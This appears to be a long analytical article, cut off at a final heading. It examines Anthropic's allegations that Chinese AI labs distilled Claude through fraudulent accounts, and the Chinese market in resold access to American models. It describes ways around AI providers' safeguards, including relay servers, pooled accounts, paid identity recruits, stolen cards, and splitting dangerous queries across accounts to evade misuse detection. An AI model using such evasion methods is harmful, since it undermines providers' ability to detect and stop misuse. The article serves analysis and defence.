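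Because similar prompts can have innocent causes, Anthropic also checks whether the content would be valuable for training a model and whether the accounts have anything else in common. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection.

When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on the first day, so a comparison with other heavy API users would be useful, but Anthropic did not publish one. Businesses that have built a product on one model usually test its successor before switching, so thousands of independent firms would be unlikely to move so much traffic in a day. A single operator could do it by changing a setting, although that operator might be the reseller rather than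 MiniMax.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

All 24,000 accounts obtained access to Claude despite the regional limits, so IP address checks did not block them. Investigators later found the addresses useful when they compared them across accounts.

Most of the 5,380 accounts in the later Moonshot case appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so they would pass a location check just as the router in Ohio does. An investigator with months of records can look instead for accounts that have used the same addresses, and a few overlaps may be enough to link them. For example, 200 accounts might connect through hundreds of different homes until a fault sends 30 of them through one server for an afternoon. That overlap links the 30 accounts, whatever country the server is in.

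However, an overlap may show only that the accounts share a reseller. If DeepSeek and Xiaomi buy from the same reseller, their requests can arrive from the same addresses, or even through the same account. Anthropic needs evidence from the request itself to identify the company behind it.

Anthropic says it used "request metadata", the information that accompanies a request, but does not describe what the metadata contained. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with indicators from the infrastructure that carried the traffic, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic has "high confidence" in all three attributions, and says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

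The match to named people is the most specific of these clues. A match to a product timetable is weaker, because AI companies release models so often that a burst of activity will often precede a release by chance. The partners' reports are good corroboration if the partners identified the companies independently, but less so if they started from indicators Anthropic gave them. Anthropic does not name the partners or explain whether they worked independently.

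There is also some doubt about the total of 16 million exchanges. If the network of 20,000 accounts supplied most of the 24,000, then most of the accounts also served unrelated customers. Anthropic must have separated those customers' exchanges from the three companies', and it doesn't explain how it did so or how large the error might be.

### The countermeasures

In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting systems to recognise distillation in API traffic, including prompts meant to draw out step-by-step reasoning, and tools to find coordinated accounts. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited, and was developing changes to its products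 and models to make Claude's answers less useful for training competing models.

None of these measures improves geolocation checks. The changes to Claude's answers are probably the hardest to get right, because clear, complete answers help both paying customers and distillers. One option is to withhold material that most customers don't need. By September, Claude was showing a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so customers still received the answer but competitors had less to train on.

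The other main change by September was in enforcement. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group, which should help against a customer that can move to a second pool. It can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

The February measures did not end the practice. Anthropic says it has since disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three it had already accused. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, about nine times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic can count only the campaigns it finds.

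### Outside checks and the companies' replies

No outside investigator has published a check of the February findings. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing them to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the announcement gives only conclusions and totals, with no IP addresses, account records or metadata samples. The company had shared similarly little about the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. It has good reasons to keep some of these details private, since they could expose innocent customers and help resellers avoid detection, but it could have let an independent auditor examine them in confidence.

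The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, a Reuters report. None had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Their early silence is weak evidence about whether the accusations are true.

The Chinese government first replied directly to such accusations months later, after Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question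 about the United States*). The ministry's statement gave no evidence that American companies had done this.

A court case would let the companies contest Anthropic's evidence, but Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the reaction. VentureBeat suggests this is because American copyright law requires a human author, so Anthropic may own no rights in Claude's answers. A breach-of-contract claim is more promising, but Anthropic would have to enforce it abroad against companies that used resellers and false accounts.

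Much of the public reaction was mockery of Anthropic's inconsistency. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts were fraudulent.

Anthropic's interest in the policy outcome matters more. It has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026), and it used the February announcement to argue for them. In January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. New evidence could explain the change. But Anthropic's claims that distillation explains Chinese progress warrant more caution than its count of accounts,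 which its own records can support.

Others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is a competitor reporting on its own users, though it has separate records. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that American agencies named six Chinese companies, including these three, in a September advisory on distillation.

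Researchers have also tried to infer which models' outputs a model was trained on from the words and phrases it tends to use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions one such analysis, which could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is unsure how much weight to give the method. The analysis does not point to Claude, but 150,000 exchanges might not visibly change a model's style.

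### Whether 16 million exchanges could matter for training

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought they were probably the work of a small team that much of the company did not know about.

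Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined 16.4 million exchanges contained about 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. He concluded that the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted that it was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities.

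The estimate depends on the assumed length of an exchange, because Anthropic did not report the actual length. An agent working on a long coding task usually resends the earlier conversation at each step. If the estimate includes that repeated text, the amount of distinct training material is much smaller.

Epoch AI reaches a similar view by comparing token counts. Researchers could distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges with Claude came to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many. At 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would come to 750 million tokens, about a fifth of the R1 figure. That is a small amount for training a flagship model, but it could be useful for one narrow skill.

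The benefit of distillation also depends on the model being trained. When R1 was the teacher, a student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a developer reach a given ability with several times less computing. It doubts this is enough to close the tenfold gap in computing between some Chinese companies and the American leaders.

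Copying answers also has limits. Lambert and Epoch AI both point out that the best models now learn largely by trial and error, which requires a company to run its own model many times. Claude's answers cannot replace those attempts, but Claude can help in other ways. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used it to grade answers, and some distillers want it to write the tens of thousands of tasks that such training needs. A company can reuse a good task repeatedly, so a token count may understate the task's value.

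Anthropic claims in its September report that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for the experiment. Its February claim that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is stronger than the published evidence supports. MiniMax would be a good test because Anthropic was watching its campaign before the company released the model it was training. Comparing that model with its predecessor, both on the skills MiniMax had targeted and on others, would give some idea of the campaign's effect.

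Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the three companies Anthropic first accused had a particular reason to distil, because independent firms struggle to obtain good training data. That may be true of those three, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, which are not small independent firms. Labs may also come to need Claude less. Lambert's later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that strong open-weight models are removing the need to use Claude or GPT as teachers.

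He also objects to the term "distillation attacks". He thinks it confuses a standard training method with abuses such as using false identities and breaking terms of service, according to *The Distillation Panic* (2026), bayesiansapien's summary of one of his essays. The distinction matters here because regional limits restrict who may use Claude, whether or not they train anything on its answers.

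Lambert noted in February that a company that considers distillation an extreme danger can keep its best models off the public API, though he expected no leading company to stop selling access. Anthropic has partly taken this approach by not opening its Mythos models to the general public, and it reports no distillation attempts against them.

### Company involvement and state direction

The evidence Anthropic describes links the accounts to company staff. In its February announcement, Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled abilities into military and intelligence systems, and refers to laboratories under the control of the Chinese Communist Party. It does not claim that any official ordered, paid for or knew about the three campaigns. On this evidence, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were acting as companies, and more would be needed to call them state-backed actors.

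Any company selling a public chatbot in China has a commercial reason to train it to avoid questions about dissidents and party leaders, because Chinese rules restrict what the chatbot may say. DeepSeek's requests for safe replies to such questions therefore don't by themselves show that it was doing government work.

The September report does describe government users. Anthropic found that Moonshot was silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, and judged that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This person was analysing surveillance data about an individual in Chengdu, including footage from cameras outside military facilities, and thought Kimi was doing the work. DeepSeek also silently forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau.

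These cases show officials, or people working for them, using Chinese AI products. They are not evidence that the state directed the distillation. If anything, they count against it, because a government in charge of the arrangement would have had a strong reason to keep military surveillance data from an American company.

Anthropic's records can show who sent a request, but they would rarely reveal a conversation between a company and a ministry. Officials may have known of the campaigns and tolerated them before February, when the accusations became public.

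## The Chinese market in resold access to American models

The resellers that supplied DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also served unrelated customers. Chinese developers call a reseller's server a transfer station. A station is probably the easiest way for a programmer in Shenzhen to reach Claude. She connects her coding software to it, pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and needs no VPN, foreign phone number or foreign card.

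Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published the fullest account of this trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May, based on desk research and informal conversations. Stations advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram, and some charge a tenth of the official price for Claude. Their customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

### Suppliers, operators and customers

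Account sellers register Claude accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Other specialists supply payment cards, proxy connections and foreign phone numbers for sign-up, and some engineers study Anthropic's software for changes in its checks.

Some of the accounts come from people paid small sums to open them. Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old Indonesian woman for *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, a later ChinaTalk investigation. The woman opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and card that brokers gave her. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, and never learned who would use the account. An Indonesian student who recruited about 20 others said each completed job paid about $3, which she split with the recruit. One broker told Cheng that he mostly used the same people overseas who had passed identity checks for cryptocurrency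 exchanges. Individual customers bring him one or two Claude accounts at a time, while operators of relays and account pools bring batches.

Resellers don't always need an account of their own. Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, says they also use free trials, stolen credit cards, card payments that the buyer later reverses, and other companies' unprotected support bots. A reseller using a support bot passes its customers' questions through a chatbot that a business runs for its own customers, and the business pays the bill. The AI company then sees a genuine customer with a valid card in a supported country.

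The station operator connects these supplies to the buyers. The operator's software forwards requests, collects payment, spreads the load and replaces accounts as Anthropic bans them. Much of this software is free to download, so new operators don't need to write their own. Community lists rank the better-known stations by price and reliability, and many smaller ones open and close.

The customers are individual developers, companies that use a station for internal work, and app makers who build the access into their own products. Smaller resellers also buy wholesale and sell to individuals on Taobao, so someone using Claude may be two or three businesses removed from Anthropic. Few people run more than one or two parts of this supply chain. When Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within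 hours.

Transfer stations are also illegal in China, where AI services have to register and pass a security assessment. The authorities generally leave small ones alone, according to Qian, but the risk of enforcement rises with size. Chinese law may therefore help to keep the stations small and numerous, which makes them harder for American companies to stop.

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* lists weak encryption, substituted models and retained data among the ministry's concerns. The ministry was warning users, not cracking down on sellers. A month earlier, Qian had judged that the government was not especially motivated to keep developers away from American models.

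### Why a dollar of tokens costs one yuan

Stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 at official prices. At the exchange rate Cheng uses, 1 yuan is about 15 cents, so the discount is about 85 percent. Chinese developers explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning the operator profits from the same customer in three ways.

One way for a station to get cheap access is to divide a subscription among several customers. Anthropic's $200 monthly subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy through its API. A station that charges 15 cents per dollar of tokens, measured at API prices, has to sell about $1,333 worth of use to recover the $200.

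Stations also resell other people's unused allowances, exploit company and university discounts, and collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts. That credit sells for only 75 cents at the usual price, less than the $3 that a broker paid for one completed job in Indonesia, so it is worth collecting only with accounts that cost almost nothing to open. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator close to nothing, but Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up.

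Another way is to give customers less than they paid for. A station can send a request for Anthropic's expensive Opus model to a cheaper Claude model, or to a Chinese one, and label the answer as Opus. It can also make customers use more tokens.

Some of the extra use is a side effect of switching accounts. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at each step, and AI companies charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, which they keep in a cache. If the station moves the customer to another account, the cache is lost. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, give the expected cost of a request as

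C = (n_in − n_cached) p_in + n_cached p_cached + n_out p_out

where n is a number of tokens and p a price per token, for new input, cached input and output. Suppose a request has 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 for cached ones and $25 for output, it costs 10.8 cents. Without the cache it costs 51.3 cents. A station that charges 15 percent of the uncached price will bill 7.7 cents, so the customer saves about 28 percent, not the advertised 85.

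The remaining way to profit is to keep the logs, which a station can do because its server handles every prompt and answer in full. Logs from coding agents are especially valuable as training data because they contain long chains of decisions on real projects, including corrections by skilled people. They may also contain passwords, business plans and personal details that a fraudster could use. Several Chinese developers have claimed that stations sell access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs.

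Qian says that nobody has verified whether operators systematically sell logs, or to whom, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate online. Later in the article she writes that the data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets, which goes further than her evidence. She also argues that operators could not charge as little as 5 or 10 percent of the official rate without income from logs, but stolen cards and substituted models could also explain such prices.

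### What audits of relays found

Researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, audited 17 relays. According to Qian, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00 percent on a medical test, compared with 83.82 percent for the same model bought from Google. The security company SOCRadar writes that the researchers found substitution in nearly half of all calls. The medical result covers one model on one test, and the researchers' calls were not a sample of what customers ask, so the figures show that substitution is common but don't measure how often an ordinary customer encounters it.

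Customers can't check which model they are using by asking its name, because the station can add an instruction telling it what to answer. Lin and colleagues built GateScope, which tests the model's behaviour instead. It sends questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography, and requires each answer to set out its reasoning steps in a fixed format. A classifier trained on the official models then predicts which one answered, using features such as correctness, number of steps and length.

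GateScope also runs a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference early, changes it midway and asks about it at the end, with unrelated talk in between. A model that gives the old preference, or none, has probably lost part of the conversation, either because the relay cut it to save money or because a weaker model was answering. Lin and colleagues ran these tests, along with checks on billing and delay, on 10 commercial gateways and found undisclosed model substitutions, poorer memory and charges that differed from the published prices. The gateways were not specifically Chinese transfer stations, so these problems are evidently not confined to sellers who evade regional limits.

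Substitution also makes it harder to estimate how much American AI reaches China this way. When the station sends a request to Qwen, the customer believes she has used Claude, but the request never reaches Anthropic.

### Qian's case against the official account

On 23 April 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. Qian argues that it is a mistake to see the proxy networks, as both accusations do, as something a few Chinese laboratories designed to extract American capabilities. In her view, the laboratories are a small part of a consumer market, and the networks would still have customers if every laboratory stopped distilling. Chinese universities, start-ups and hobbyists have little capital, and agents consume many tokens, so buyers want low prices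 as well as access.

This criticism applies more to the memo than to Anthropic, which wrote in February that the laboratories use commercial resellers and that one network mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. Both accounts could also be true, since most customers could be hobbyists while most requests come from a few laboratories. Qian gives no count of customers or requests, and nobody has published a figure for hobbyists to compare with the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

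Her other main claim is that each control has produced a matching trade in evasion.

| Anthropic's control | Trade that grew in response |
|---|---|
| Blocking by country | Relay servers and proxy networks abroad |
| Foreign phone number at sign-up | Platforms that receive the verification message |
| Foreign card with a matching billing address | Card merchants |
| Photo ID and live selfie | Forged documents, deepfakes and paid recruits |

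Controls make access more expensive, so resellers can profit by offering it more cheaply. Qian compares this with the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, which created a large domestic trade in VPNs. She also stresses the harm to people outside the dispute. A criminal can reuse facial data collected for a Claude identity check to open a fraudulent bank account, and the person whose face was used, often in a poor country, may face the legal consequences. The resale market's suppliers of phone numbers and stolen cards also serve other kinds of fraud.

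Qian's experience suggests that some people don't need resellers. She writes that she can use Claude in mainland China through a VPN connection in Singapore without triggering an identity check.

Cheng concludes that blocking rarely stops determined users, but it did affect two of the customers she interviewed. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a company that makes an AI image generator, usually needs six or seven Claude subscriptions and has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He says he might spend the money on Gemini if he loses another. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid about $190 for an account that he never managed to open.

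Unreliable access will put off many casual users, but probably before it deters the users who pose a security risk. A student may give up after losing $190, while a military contractor with a budget can buy another account.

### Counting the relays

Team Cymru, an American security firm, tried to measure the market by scanning for servers that run relay software. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days and that its count later passed 80,000. About 87 percent of the original 10,867 ran the newer of two programs by the same developer.

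The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no host had more than about 11 percent of them. Even if the largest host removed all its relays, about 9,700 of the first 10,867 would remain.

An unknown number of these servers may be private and not sell access to people in China. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that companies typically use such gateways internally to store repeated answers and reduce their bills. Qian also found Chinese developers who had built private relays to keep their data away from commercial stations.

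Team Cymru has more direct evidence of Chinese use for one cluster of relays on rented American servers. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster, or about 13 addresses per relay. That ratio would fit a relay shared by a small group of friends or colleagues, though one address could also belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. Over eight days in late August, the cluster carried about 14 terabytes of uploads and more than 7 terabytes of downloads.

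Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but acknowledged that it could not see the prompts or answers and so could not confirm distillation or any other abuse.

Ordinary coding agents could produce the same ratio, because they resend the conversation at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,500 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Over 40 steps it sends

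40 × 20,000 + 1,500 × (40 × 39 / 2) = 1,970,000 tokens

and receives 20,000, a ratio of about 98 to 1. The ratio in bytes will be lower, because AI services usually send answers in small pieces, each wrapped in formatting. If the formatting makes answers five times as large, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. Team Cymru's figure lies between the two.

In simple distillation, by contrast, a relay would download more than it uploaded, since a request for a worked solution to a mathematics problem might send 200 tokens and receive 2,000. But Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use by agents, which would produce the same traffic as a programmer at work. The ratio therefore suggests that the 17 relays carried agent traffic, but it doesn't show whether anyone was collecting the answers for training. Anthropic could learn a little more by comparing it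 with the ratio for Claude's coding customers in permitted countries.

The 81 gigabytes are also less than 1 percent of the 14 terabytes uploaded in the American cluster, where the ratio was only about 2 to 1. A rented server can do several jobs at once, and much of the cluster's traffic probably went to other AI companies, reached Claude by another route, or had nothing to do with text models.

### Residential proxy sellers among the sponsors

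Markovic reports that the main relay program has 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen resell AI models, seven sell residential proxies, and two deal in accounts. Of the remaining two, one runs a delivery network for relay traffic and the other resells image and video tools.

The seven proxy sellers evidently regard relay operators as likely customers. An operator could use home connections to register many accounts without having them all appear at one address, and to send requests to Anthropic through homes instead of from its own server. A barred user might then depend on a residential proxy without renting one.

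The list of sponsors doesn't show how many operators buy proxies, or whether any of the 10,867 relays used one to reach an AI company. Team Cymru saw 17 relays contact Anthropic directly, without hiding their addresses. A paid advertisement also doesn't show where a proxy seller got its connections, or whether the relay program's developer checked.

Team Cymru has given the relays' IP addresses to the affected AI companies. That should help with relays that connect directly. If a relay uses residential proxies, though, Anthropic would see only home IP addresses, which would not match the list.

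### Following the payments

Customers pay the station, and the station or its account merchant pays the AI company. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency from customers. Most of it was in stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar.

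The survey counted services, not sales, so a station that takes cryptocurrency from one customer in a hundred counts the same as one that accepts only cryptocurrency. The headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, gives the figure as 40 percent of transactions, which the survey did not measure. Stations also accept WeChat and Alipay, so many customers in China don't need cryptocurrency.

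Cryptocurrency payments appear on public shared ledgers called blockchains, so an investigator can follow money between wallets and look for the ones that many stations use. But 方 reports that payments to these services mostly pass through outside processors or companies that hold money for customers. Such companies often mix many customers' funds in one wallet, so tracing a payment further requires their internal records.

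Chainalysis also found that payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis suggests that users were rushing to try the new capabilities, but says its data cannot confirm this. Laboratories may account for part of the rise, since nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within a day. Hobbyists also like to try new models, and the wallet data cannot be used to separate the two groups.

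China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an *Economist* investigation into payment cards funded with cryptocurrency. Some issuers ask for little or no proof of identity, and the cards are often used to pay for Claude and ChatGPT on behalf of Chinese users. Such cards make AI companies' payment checks less reliable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have decided for themselves whom to serve, apart from a Commerce Department directive on two Anthropic models that lasted from June until 1 July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. For most of 2026, then, Chainalysis was wrong to say that the US government bars people in China from Claude and ChatGPT, and to describe the whole trade as a way around American export controls. A payment to a transfer station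 is evidence that someone broke a company's terms, but not by itself evidence of an export offence.

### A state-backed user among the hobbyists

A residential proxy changes the address on a customer's requests, but a transfer station replaces nearly everything that could identify her.

| What Anthropic sees | Customer with her own account, through a residential proxy | Customer of a transfer station |
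|---|---|---|
| IP address | A home in a supported country | The station, or a proxy the station rents |
| Account and login history | Hers | A pooled account's |
| Payment | Hers | The station's or an account merchant's |
| Prompts | Hers alone | Hers, mixed with other customers' |

Suppose a station has 2,000 customers who each send 100 requests a day, and it spreads the requests evenly over 200 accounts. One customer is a contractor for a Chinese intelligence agency. Each account carries 1,000 requests a day, including one from the contractor every two days. If Anthropic bans an account for one of his requests, the station sends his next one through another account. He may not notice the ban, which mainly inconveniences students and programmers.

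insidejob's *AI Service Proxies* reproduces an entry from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks involving AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The entry warns that this mixture of traffic can make malicious activity difficult to detect and block. It lists hacking commands and phishing messages among the possible uses of resold access. It also marks the technique as one that investigators have seen in real attacks, though this label does not distinguish hacking from distillation.

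Qian goes further, arguing that resale undermines a large part of AI safety practice. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same route as a programmer, and could split the work into harmless-looking questions sent through different accounts. AI companies search for patterns across accounts, but she thinks such an attack would be much harder to detect than spam, which is obviously repetitive.

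Her argument is stronger on identification than on control. She writes that the station's operator, not the American company, controls the running of the model, but that is true only when the operator substitutes another model. Otherwise Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and Anthropic can read the prompt and refuse a dangerous request, whoever sent it. But it loses the ability to connect that request with the sender's others and to keep the person out afterwards.

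Agents reduce that loss, because a single request late in a job may contain the whole job up to that point. An investigator who finds one suspicious request in a pooled account can often read what led to it, even if the other 999 requests that day came from other users. This doesn't help when a careful user starts a new conversation for each small question.

State-backed users also have reason to avoid commercial stations, because the operator can read and keep everything they send. The Ministry of State Security described much the same danger to developers. An established hacking group might prefer to pool its own accounts, as UNC5673 did. Commercial stations seem more likely to attract contractors, police units and military researchers who want help with routine work and are less careful, but this is an inference.

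No published case shows a state-backed hacking group using a commercial transfer station. The closest case is a Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the military, who was hidden among the company's other customers without trying to hide.

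## Identity checks, software fingerprints and account bans

A transfer station replaces a customer's address, account and payment details with its own, so an AI company that wants to enforce regional limits needs other evidence. In 2026, Anthropic asked some users for a photo ID and a selfie, had its coding software add a hidden mark to certain prompts, and closed accounts whose overall record looked suspicious.

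### The identity check

Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers only broadly, as access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes reports that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also trigger a check.

An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. The document must be the unexpired physical original, and Anthropic does not accept scans, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. A privacy policy in force since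 8 July covers the individual Free, Pro and Max plans.

Persona keeps the ID and selfie images. Anthropic says it does not copy them, but its staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page does not give a period. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, though it may disclose the data in response to valid legal demands. Storing the images with Persona protects users if someone hacks Anthropic's systems, but not if someone hacks Persona or a court orders disclosure.

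A customer who verifies on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. These details are the part of the check most relevant to Anthropic's ownership rule, but the registration number helps only if someone uses it to trace the owners. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary could answer every question in the check truthfully. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude through such subsidiaries and through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure.

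In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API to present a government ID from a supported country. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The country requirement could exclude a Chinese engineer in Berlin whose only photo ID is her passport, even though OpenAI serves Germany. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" and does not list the exceptions, so users can't tell in advance whether it will accept a particular passport.

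### Russian and Chinese passports

In late October, users began complaining that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram in *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). EconoTimes later reported mixed results for people with Chinese passports.

| User, as reported | Document | Outcome |
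|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa | Russian passport | Suspended immediately |
| Users in Georgia and Armenia | Russian documents | Similar problems |
| Subscriber to a Max plan | Chinese passport | Accepted, but lost access later |
| Another user | Not stated | Approved on 31 October, closed after a second review on 12 November |
| Other users | Chinese passports | Still using Claude |

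Claude is available in New Zealand, and Anthropic's published rules do not mention citizenship. If the first user's account is accurate and complete, Anthropic suspended a permitted customer two days after charging him for his subscription. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans, and Anthropic has not publicly addressed the complaints.

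The Chinese cases make a simple nationality rule unlikely, at least for China. Anthropic may already have suspected many of the people it asked for ID, and would then have banned some of them whatever document they showed. People who pass a check also have little reason to post about it.

However, users say the bans came straight after the upload, which suggests that the passport played some part. Meduza notes that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. That pattern would fit a system that treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives unless another document contradicts it. Such a rule would often be right about people with a Russian passport and other suspicious signs on their account, but it would also ban recent emigrants, including some who left to escape Russia's government. A local driving licence, which Anthropic accepts, is usually better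 evidence of where someone lives.

One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said its automated systems had found many signals of rule-breaking, which staff had then reviewed. Nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is genuine. If it is, and his ban was as immediate as the others, staff probably reviewed the signals before he uploaded anything.

### Borrowed identities

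Requiring a live selfie and a physical document makes forged papers and deepfakes harder to use, but it does little to stop paid recruits, who can use their own faces and documents. A successful check shows that a particular person was in front of the camera once, and Anthropic cannot tell from it who uses the account afterwards.

The check could still make accounts scarcer if each person could verify only one. The hypothetical reseller that opens 500 accounts a day would need 500 new people a day, or 182,500 a year. Finding that many people would be harder than paying them. At the $3 that an Indonesian recruiter received for each completed job, the payments would total $1,500 a day, or less than half a cent for each of the 670 exchanges an account carries.

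Without such a limit, the reseller could use the same few hundred people repeatedly. Anthropic has not said whether it compares new faces with earlier ones. Persona's facial templates could make this possible, which would make the check more useful against resellers. But Persona would have to keep the templates and search them whenever someone new applied, which would be more intrusive for everyone else.

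Repeated checks may help, because a genuine customer can easily take another selfie, while a reseller has to find the person recruited for the first check again. But permitted users also have to repeat the process, and some complained to EconoTimes about support pages that kept redirecting them.

Accounts on other companies' cloud platforms may avoid Anthropic's identity check. Okta, which sells login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models. One charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and said it used the credit that Amazon's cloud gives new customers. Another published a sample answer with an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud, though its answers in Okta's test did not include one. Google requires new cloud customers to register a payment card, which is a much weaker check than a passport.

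Both services had fewer than 1,000 users, which is small compared with the pools Anthropic reported. They also advertised in English, and the Chinese trade appears to be much larger.

Okta, which sells passkey support, recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, when someone signs up. A passkey proves that the same device is present each time and reveals nothing about the owner's name, face or country. Okta has not yet seen passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, though this may be because few services require them. It accepts that a determined person could still open an account, but argues that passkeys would make it too expensive for bots to open thousands. Passkeys would be a cheap first barrier to bulk registration, and honest customers would accept them much more easily than a facial scan.

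### The marker in Claude Code

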